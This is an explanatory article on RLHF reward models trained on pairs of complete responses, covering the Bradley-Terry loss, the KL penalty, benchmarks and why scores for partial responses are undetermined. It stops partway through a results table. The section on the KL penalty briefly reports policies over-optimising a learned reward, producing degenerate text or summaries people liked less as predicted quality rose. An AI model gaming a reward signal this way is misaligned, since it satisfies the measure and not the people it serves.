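# Reward models trained on pairs of complete responses, and why they cannot score partial ones

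## Background: language models, human preferences and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and returns a number estimating how good people would find it. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on the judgments of paid readers, then use the models to score the millions of texts that a training run produces, which are too many for the readers to judge. The most common kind is the trajectory-level reward model, which gives a single score to a prompt together with a complete response. (In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is one complete run of a program.) It is trained on pairs of complete responses, each labeled with the response a person preferred. That training does not determine what score a partial response should get. However, language models produce text in small pieces, and engineers often want to score a response before it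 is finished.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each token therefore depends on the prompt and on everything before it. The loop ends when the program draws a special end-of-sequence token.

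Write x for the prompt and y for a response of n tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the single draws:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, the policy is the rule by which the program picks its next action. For text, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model that someone is training or steering, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response is the whole text that the model writes for a prompt, up to its end-of-sequence token. A partial response, or prefix, is a response cut off before its end. When a language model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results, the response is the whole sequence of actions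 and observations.

Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Australia and the model has so far written "The capital of Australia is". The next token may begin "Canberra", which is right, or "Sydney", which is wrong. Both answers share this prefix, so a reader who stops here cannot tell which is coming.

### Comparisons in place of rules

A network that has only learned to predict web text does not yet answer questions well. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only to predict the next token, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training that included human preferences, gave the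 name and the dates of his two terms and then stopped.

It is easy to see that the second answer is better, but hard to write a rule that a computer could use to judge every answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people wanted.

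Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people choose between pairs of summaries and checked how often ROUGE favoured the same one. ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the team's best models.

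Imitating good examples only partly removes the need for a rule. Stiennon and colleagues point out that next-token training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym. People can also recognise some things they cannot demonstrate. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, though nobody could have steered its joints through the movement by hand.

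That leaves asking people to judge what the model produces. Ziegler and colleagues tried having labellers grade texts from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would put texts in roughly the same order but give them different grades. If many grades fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Grades also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output. Comparisons need no scale, and although in the best case a comparison carries less information than a grade, comparisons were almost as useful in the team's experiments on artificial tasks.

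Human preference judgments are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, two labellers made the same choice 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) screened and trained their labellers more carefully, and these labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A score learned from such data reflects the preferences of a particular group of people, who differ among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that it does not represent any broader notion of human values.

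The usual model for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the chance that one item beats another depends on a hidden strength of each. Work on such rankings goes back at least to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, cited in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. Bradley later wrote in *Paired Comparisons* that the most notable applications of such methods were in food technology, marketing research and sport. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to train game-playing programs and simulated robots from comparisons of short video clips, with a learned reward for each time step. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to large pretrained language models in 2019 and gave one score to the whole text. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it to produce summaries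 that people preferred to those written by the Reddit users themselves. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions of all kinds, and ChatGPT made the method famous later that year.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the InstructGPT version became the standard recipe. It begins with supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on roughly 13,000 such prompts with their answers, using ordinary next-token prediction, so that it would at least answer in the right form.

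The team next trained a reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several responses from best to worst. The team took the supervised model and replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained this network with the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other, to get a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y.

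In the last stage, the supervised model becomes the policy. It writes responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers can repeat the process by collecting fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

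The last stage does not maximise the score alone. Its objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score over the training prompts and the responses that the policy itself writes for them. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage started; Lambert, in *Regularization*, describes it as the strong, general model from the previous stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved away from the reference model:

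KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. A response that the policy writes one time in a hundred and the reference model one time in ten thousand contributes the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely write. In one of their tasks, writing vivid continuations of passages from novels, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6. At that divergence, the trained model's 24-token continuations are, on geometric average, about 400 times as probable under the trained model as under the original one.

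The factor β sets the weight of this penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to raise its score. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves some variety in the model's output, helps keep the text coherent and on topic (which labellers on the style tasks did not have to judge), and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. When they dropped the penalty and rewarded a model for positive sentiment, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues measured less extreme cases by training a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties. People liked the summaries better at first, but as the penalty weakened further, the summaries got worse while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human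 preferences.

The objective has an exact solution, which both Ziegler and colleagues and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, write down:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each complete response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, scoring one point higher than another response raises a response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the factor is about 22,000. They had scaled the scores so that one point was one standard deviation, so the best policy still strongly favours high scores at this setting. In practice, training does not fully reach this optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant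 gap to it after two million sampled continuations.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that follows the initial next-token stage. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer (to a mathematics problem, for example), so no reward model is needed. Many developers have dropped the penalty in this kind of training. According to Lambert's lecture, the recipes for GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models, two families of Chinese language models, omit it. He links its smaller role to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Developers who have kept the penalty mostly use a small, fixed β.

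### One score for many decisions

Developers also use reward models with language models that they leave unchanged. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, covers two ways of doing so during generation. In best-of-N, the language model writes N complete responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model therefore scores only finished text, as it does in the scoring step of RLHF. In reward-guided decoding, reward scores influence the choice of tokens during generation, so the reward model must score unfinished text.

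Even in training, the reward model scores whole responses, while the policy generates them one token at a time. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a time step and note that their reward model gives rewards only for entire summaries, with none at the steps in between. A policy that writes a 40-token summary therefore samples 40 times but receives one score, after the last token. The reward r(x, y) does not decompose into per-token terms, but the KL penalty does, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens and its logarithm is therefore a sum. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at each token in this way.

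The human judgments used to train r(x, y) apply to whole responses. Labellers read both texts to the end and say which they prefer, without saying where in the text one became better than the other. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and the 24th token, cut off at that full stop. In training, they gave any continuation without such a full stop a fixed reward of −1. The labellers therefore rarely, if ever, had to judge a sentence that broke off in the middle.

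Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that the usual implementation computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the text, which in training is normally the end-of-sequence token. The software will also return a score for unfinished text, such as "The capital of Australia is".

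## How a reward model is trained on winning and losing responses

A reward model's score gets its meaning only from training.

### Collecting the comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues sampled most of the responses for their comparisons from supervised models and some from models already trained with PPO. A labeller read four to nine responses to a prompt, graded each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked them all. The team told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, so the scores reflect those instructions as well as the labellers' own preferences. It reversed that priority for the final evaluation.

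A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Each response appears in K − 1 of these pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response could therefore contribute to K − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses, which stopped the overfitting. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response once rather than once for each pair containing it. One training step covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

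Wu describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better response instead of a person and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Many open reward models use both human and AI labels. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for instance, was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, partly labelled by people and partly synthesised by AI, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

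*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest open effort of this kind. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of labels, using search engines for factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and chose pairs similar to those it got wrong to label next. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human work.

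The team also measured how much human labour contributed. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while labellers who also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the team's starting model.

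### One number from the last token

The linear layer that produces a reward model's single score is often called a scalar head. If h is the internal state at the last token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, the score is

r(x, y) = w · h + b

The head multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in the list w, sums the results and adds a constant b. Training adjusts w together with the rest of the network.

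The network's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so developers read the score at the last token, the only position where the state depends on the whole response. Responses in a training batch differ in length, and the software pads the shorter ones. The sample code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore finds the last token in each text that isn't padding before it applies the head.

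The same head could compute a number at every earlier token, and some software does so. Standard training and scoring discard these numbers, as Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. The ordinary reward models he trained picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when scoring complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when scoring the first halves.

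A reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters, because training larger reward models could be unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for reward models. Scoring a response takes one pass through the reward model, while writing it takes the policy one pass per token.

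### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so one writes each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

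P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Training uses maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the network parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes the loss

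L = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the score difference as its input, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Writing d for the difference and θ for the network's parameters, the gradient is

∇L = −(1 − σ(d)) · ( ∇r(x, winner) − ∇r(x, loser) )

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This weight is the probability the model had assigned to the loser being preferred.

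Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the preferred response a 0.69 chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and the gradient weight is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the weight 0.69. The update would then be more than twice as strong and in the opposite direction. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong response. This contradicts the statement in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that gradients are largest when the two scores are similar. A mislabelled pair therefore produces the strongest update when the model is confident in the response that should have been preferred.

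If many people judge the same pair and 69% choose response A, training pushes the difference d up and down equally when σ(d) = 0.69, which is again at d = 0.8. The difference therefore measures how far opinion favors one response. A small flaw that every reader notices can produce a large difference in scores, while a serious error that half the readers miss may produce none.

Most pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the difference between the two scores grows. Nothing in the formula limits how confident the network becomes about its training examples, so developers usually train on the data only once. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that eight of their eighteen best reward models had been trained on the data twice.

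### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

Suppose one adds a quantity c(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the response, to every score. The difference becomes

( r(x, winner) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, loser) + c(x) ) = r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)

Adding the same offset c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the loss or the predicted preferences, because the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would fit a label as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The offset can also differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. So if a poem scores 3 and an explanation of tax law scores 1, the training data doesn't support concluding that the poem is better.

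The scores for each prompt include an offset common to all responses to that prompt. This offset depends on the network's initial state and the parameters that all prompts share, and the labels do not correct it. Ouyang and colleagues removed one arbitrary constant by shifting all scores so that the answers written by their labellers averaged zero, but a single shift does not change the differences between prompts.

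Adding an offset c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy in reinforcement learning with the KL penalty. The offset multiplies exp(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor for every response to that prompt, and the normalising term Z(x) cancels it. The offset does not affect best-of-N either, since best-of-N compares answers to one prompt. It can cause errors when developers use reward models to filter training data, another common use that Malik and colleagues mention. A rule such as "discard every response that scores below zero" compares scores across prompts, so it can discard good answers to one question and keep bad answers to another.

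The labels determine the scale of the scores but not their offset. Doubling every score would raise the difference from 0.8 to 1.6 and the predicted preference from 69% to 83%, which would no longer match the labels.

### How often reward models pick the better response

A single score means little, so researchers usually test a reward model on pairs that it did not see in training and count how often the preferred response gets the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6%, which is about as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

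A reward model's accuracy can exceed that agreement rate, because the model can learn to predict the majority's choice. If every pair divided the labellers in the same proportion, 73% agreement would mean an 84-to-16 split, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen labeller 84% of the time. If the labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 73%. The InstructGPT reward models may therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

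Later benchmarks mostly use pairs in which one response is clearly better or correct. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used one, but top models soon scored above 90% on it, and high scores stopped being informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Liu and colleagues noted that 16 of the 20 leading models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

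*RewardBench 2* is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gets 25%. One group of prompts adds a precise constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which response obeys it.

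The Skywork-Reward-V2 models use only the Bradley-Terry loss and have at most 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences (PPE) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
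| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 70.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

INF-ORM was the best open reward model before the Skywork release. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general chat models prompted to judge the responses. RM-Bench tests whether a model recognises better content despite differences in style, and JudgeBench uses difficult pairs from fields such as mathematics and programming. Malik and colleagues' leaderboard also ranks the 8B model first, with the same 84.1 on RewardBench 2. The Skywork model's lead over language models does not extend to the strongest reasoning models of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 86.2% on JudgeBench and got every programming pair right, while the Skywork model got 78.6%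 of those pairs right.

By 2026, models that write out their judgements had roughly caught up with reward models that write nothing and only output a score. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a language model a reusable set of evaluation instructions. It reports an average of 86.2 over three benchmarks with a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.1 with a 122-billion-parameter one, against 85.6 for the Skywork reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters. These differences are small, and they come from the paper that presents the competing method.

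A reward model's accuracy on pairs is a better guide to how well it will pick the best of several responses than to how well it will train a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The link was weak in reinforcement learning. Among the 17 reward models with which the team ran PPO, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy. A developer who downloads the top-scoring reward model may therefore get a poorer policy than one who trains a lower-scoring reward model from the policy's own base model.

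### Objections to the Bradley-Terry assumption

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number per response explains every comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common criticisms that the model has no outcome for ties, requires preferences to be transitive, does not account for which alternatives were available, and reduces all kinds of quality to one number.

Ties are the easiest to deal with. Labellers in the InstructGPT project could mark responses as equally good, and the team dropped those pairs before training. This loses information, but the model can still represent a tie as two equal scores. The Bradley–Terry model can also be extended to more than two outcomes; *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites an extension for ordered responses from 1986. RewardBench 2 tests how reward models handle ties, using questions such as "Name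 a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with smaller gaps among the correct colours than between correct and wrong answers. The 8B Skywork model scored 81.2 on these questions and the 0.6B version only 34.0. A 70B Bradley–Terry model from Malik's team reached 88.3, close to the 90.6 of the best language-model judge, so the loss does not prevent good results.

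A deeper problem is that the Bradley-Terry model assumes preferences are transitive. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score differences add up to 1.6 and the model must predict that A beats C 83% of the time. In a real group, most people may prefer C to A instead. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. Any method that reduces the votes to one score per response has to discard the cycle. A judge that compares two responses at a time could reproduce it, but reinforcement learning has to make some responses more probable than others, and a cycle gives no basis for choosing which.

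Mixed preferences do more practical damage, because training the policy can magnify them. If 70% of readers prefer a brief answer and 30% a detailed one, the best difference in scores is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which correctly describes the division of opinion. However, the formula for the best policy divides this difference by β before taking the exponential. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the best policy writes the brief answer about 4,800 times as often as the detailed one.

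A reward model can also predict several scores instead of one. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, predicts 19 separate qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. It can therefore reward different qualities for a question about code than for a story request, but two readers who ask the same question still get the same weights. ArmoRM averaged 67.4 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, far below the newer Skywork models. However, the benchmarks in that comparison mostly have one right choice per pair, so they are of little use for measuring how well a model handles readers who disagree. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences with results for 24 model configurations, is meant to fill this gap.

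Another objection, made in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), is that if winning responses in the data tend to be detailed and polite, the model will reward those qualities even where they are irrelevant. Older models had this weakness. In RM-Bench's hardest condition for style, INF-ORM chose correctly 54.0% of the time, and an earlier 27B Skywork model did so 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 86.5% with the same kind of loss, so most of the bias seems to have come from the data.

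Researchers have also tried changing the loss, but so far this has helped less reliably than improving the labels. Labellers often record how much better one response is, which the plain loss ignores. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, so that in a pair with grades of 5 and 2, the winner had to score at least 3 points higher than the loser before the model gave it an even chance of being preferred. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Other losses use a whole ranking at once. Liu and colleagues compared several modified versions of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and found that none beat the original on average, though they caution that this covers only one family of models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader probabilistic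 model, which leaves room for better alternatives.

### Where pairwise reward models are used now

Liu and colleagues argue that pairwise reward models are still needed alongside verifiable rewards, because simple rules cannot capture many human preferences. For example, a program can check a sum, but not whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still calls the Bradley-Terry loss the default objective for pairwise data, and applies it to whole reasoning traces.

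Pairwise scores can also supplement a verifier. If a software-repair agent makes eight attempts and all of them pass the tests, they receive the same reward, which gives no basis for favouring one over another. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) groups the attempts by outcome, compares complete attempts in pairs within each group, and fits one Bradley-Terry score per attempt. This is close to the model's original use, in which each item has its own strength and no network predicts it. A scheme borrowed from Swiss-style tournaments reduces the 28 possible comparisons among eight attempts to 20. The method centres the scores after each fitting step, since only their relative values matter.

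The main alternatives to scalar reward models for open-ended tasks are generative reward models, language models that write out a judgement before giving a verdict. Some first receive or write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Wu attributes their growing popularity to the reasoning ability of newer language models and to the finer detail of written criticism. They take more compute to run because they generate text for each verdict. Scalar models are still used alongside them. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, trains the same 7-billion-parameter language model on preferences from several sources, including two scalar reward models, GPT-4o's judgements and a rubric-based model.

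Nearly all of these methods need a finished answer. A program that checks a mathematical result needs the result, and unit tests need code that runs. Under the standard instructions, which Lambert reproduces, a language-model judge compares two complete answers. Software agents are compared only after their runs end. The main exception is process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Replacing a pairwise reward model with a verifier or a written judgement may improve the evaluation, but it usually does not make it available sooner.

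## Why the score holds only for finished responses, and what models return for unfinished ones

A reward model's score for an unfinished response has no guaranteed meaning, because of gaps in the labels, the loss and the training data. Each gap is a problem on its own and has a different remedy.

### Labels, loss and data

People label finished answers, and the better of two summaries may have the weaker opening. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that people find incomplete texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

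The loss uses only the score at the last token. Training also changes the hidden states at earlier tokens, because the last token's state depends on them. But it changes them to improve the final score, so scores computed from those earlier states may not be meaningful.

The training data contain only complete responses, so a text that stops mid-clause is unlike anything the model was trained on.

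Developers can close these gaps separately. They can truncate the responses in each pair and keep the original label, which changes the data without new human work. They can keep the complete responses and add a loss at every token, as Nikulkov does. Or they can pay people to judge fragments, which is the most expensive option and leaves the labellers with the difficulty Rashid and colleagues describe.

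The effect of leaving partial responses out of training depends on the type of network. Most current reward models are causal, meaning that each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Processing a complete response therefore also computes the states for all of its prefixes, although the training loss doesn't use them. Some reward models are encoders, such as DeBERTa, which was designed to classify text rather than write it. In an encoder, each token's state also depends on the tokens after it, so a cut-off response is an input the network didn't process in training.

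### What the loss leaves undetermined

Rashid and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses and still assign any real number to a partial response.

The loss is a sum with one term per pair, and each term contains the scores of two complete responses, so changing the score of a partial response doesn't change the loss. The end-of-sequence token ensures that no text is both complete and partial. Without it, "Canberra." could be both a whole answer and the start of a longer one, and the loss would constrain its score as a finished answer.

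The paper's proof relies on there being more unknowns than equations. The score of any prefix is written as the sum of its tokens' rewards, where each token's reward may depend on the prompt and all the text before that token. Training fixes only the total for the complete response. Suppose that a three-token response has a total of 1.2. Its token rewards could be 0, 0 and 1.2, which gives prefix scores of 0 and 0 before the end. They could also be 5, −9 and 5.2, which gives prefix scores of 5 and −4. Both sets add up to 1.2, so the training data cannot determine which is correct.

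The freedom is large enough to reverse every judgement about partial responses. Take any reward function r₁ and define a second one, r₂, which equals r₁ for texts that end with the end-of-sequence token and −r₁ for all others. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the two functions might give these scores:

| Text | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital." with end token | 1.2 | 1.2 |
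| "Sydney is the capital." with end token | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Canberra" | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| "Sydney" | −2.0 | 2.0 |

If a labeller prefers the Canberra answer, both functions have a loss of 0.37 on the pair. Their losses are also equal on every other pair of complete responses, so neither more data of the same kind nor a benchmark of complete responses would distinguish them. They also pick the same winner in best-of-N and give the same reward at the end of each response in PPO. They differ only on unfinished text. If a program added r/β to the language model's next-token scores, with β = 1, r₁ would multiply the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" by about 55, and r₂ would divide them by the same factor.

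Besides the offset c(x) for each prompt, discussed in the previous section, the loss leaves the score of each partial response undetermined. A pair of 200-token responses fixes only the difference between their two final scores, leaving open the scores of up to 398 partial responses.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a less extreme case, a reward model that gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which gets the whole score. Such a model can score complete responses correctly. But if a program uses it to steer generation, every candidate for the next token gets a reward of zero until the final token, so the reward model has no effect until the rest of the response is already written.

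Reinforcement learning with the same complete scores would change the probability of the first word. Suppose that the reference model writes the Canberra and Sydney answers equally often and that β = 1. By the formula for the best policy, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 raise the share of Canberra answers from 50% to 69%. The two answers differ in their first word, so this policy has to favour "Canberra" there. A program that steers with prefix scores of zero leaves the probability of that word at 50%.

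### Why rewards for single steps escaped the problem

The Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't cause this by itself. Christiano and colleagues used a similar loss in 2017 and obtained a usable reward for every time step. Their reward network takes one observation o and one action a and returns a number r(o, a). To predict which of two clips a person would prefer, they added up the rewards in each clip:

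P(A preferred to B) = σ( sum of r(o, a) over clip A − sum of r(o, a) over clip B )

The clips lasted a second or two and came from longer runs, so people judged fragments and the reward model was trained on fragments. Every step in a clip also counted toward the loss. Language reward models trained on pairs of complete responses lack all three of these features.

The sum constrains the reward for each step because similar steps occur in many clips. If the network overrates one movement of a simulated robot by 5 points and underrates the next by 5, the total for that clip is still correct. But each movement also occurs in other clips without the other, and those totals would be wrong. With enough varied clips, the comparisons determine the individual rewards fairly well. If all clips have the same length, however, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison, so that constant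 remains undetermined.

Writing a language model's reward as a sum of token rewards does not bring this benefit, because each token's reward can depend on all the text before it. The proof of Theorem 1 already uses such a sum, and the prefix scores remain unconstrained. For example, one can raise the reward of "Canberra" by 5 and lower the reward of any token directly after it by 5. Every complete response keeps its total, but the score of the prefix "Canberra" rises by 5. A reward network that receives only the current observation and action has little scope to compensate in this way, because its next input may contain no information about the previous step. The limit therefore comes from how developers build reward models for language, with one score for a whole text and a network that receives all of it.

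### What ordinary reward models return halfway

Theorem 1 describes which functions the loss permits, but training does not choose among them arbitrarily. It seems unlikely to produce r₂, whose scores reverse at the end-of-sequence token. A causal model applies the same weights at every position, so if a response opens with an insult, the states just after the insult may already encode that the response is bad. The head may then return a low score there, even though it was never trained to. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

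The most direct test comes from the ordinary reward models that Nikulkov trained for comparison with his own method. He started from seven chat models, six from the Qwen3 family and one Llama. He took about 80,000 public preference pairs from Skywork, kept a tenth for testing, and trained on the rest for one pass with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. For each test pair, he compared each model's outputs at the last tokens of the two responses and, separately, at their middle tokens. The second comparison gives the middle-token accuracy. He also recorded the average squared change in the output from one token to the next, and the average squared distance between the intermediate outputs and the final one. The last two columns of the table give the square roots of these averages, in reward points.

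| Base model | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, first half | Typical change per token | Typical distance from final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
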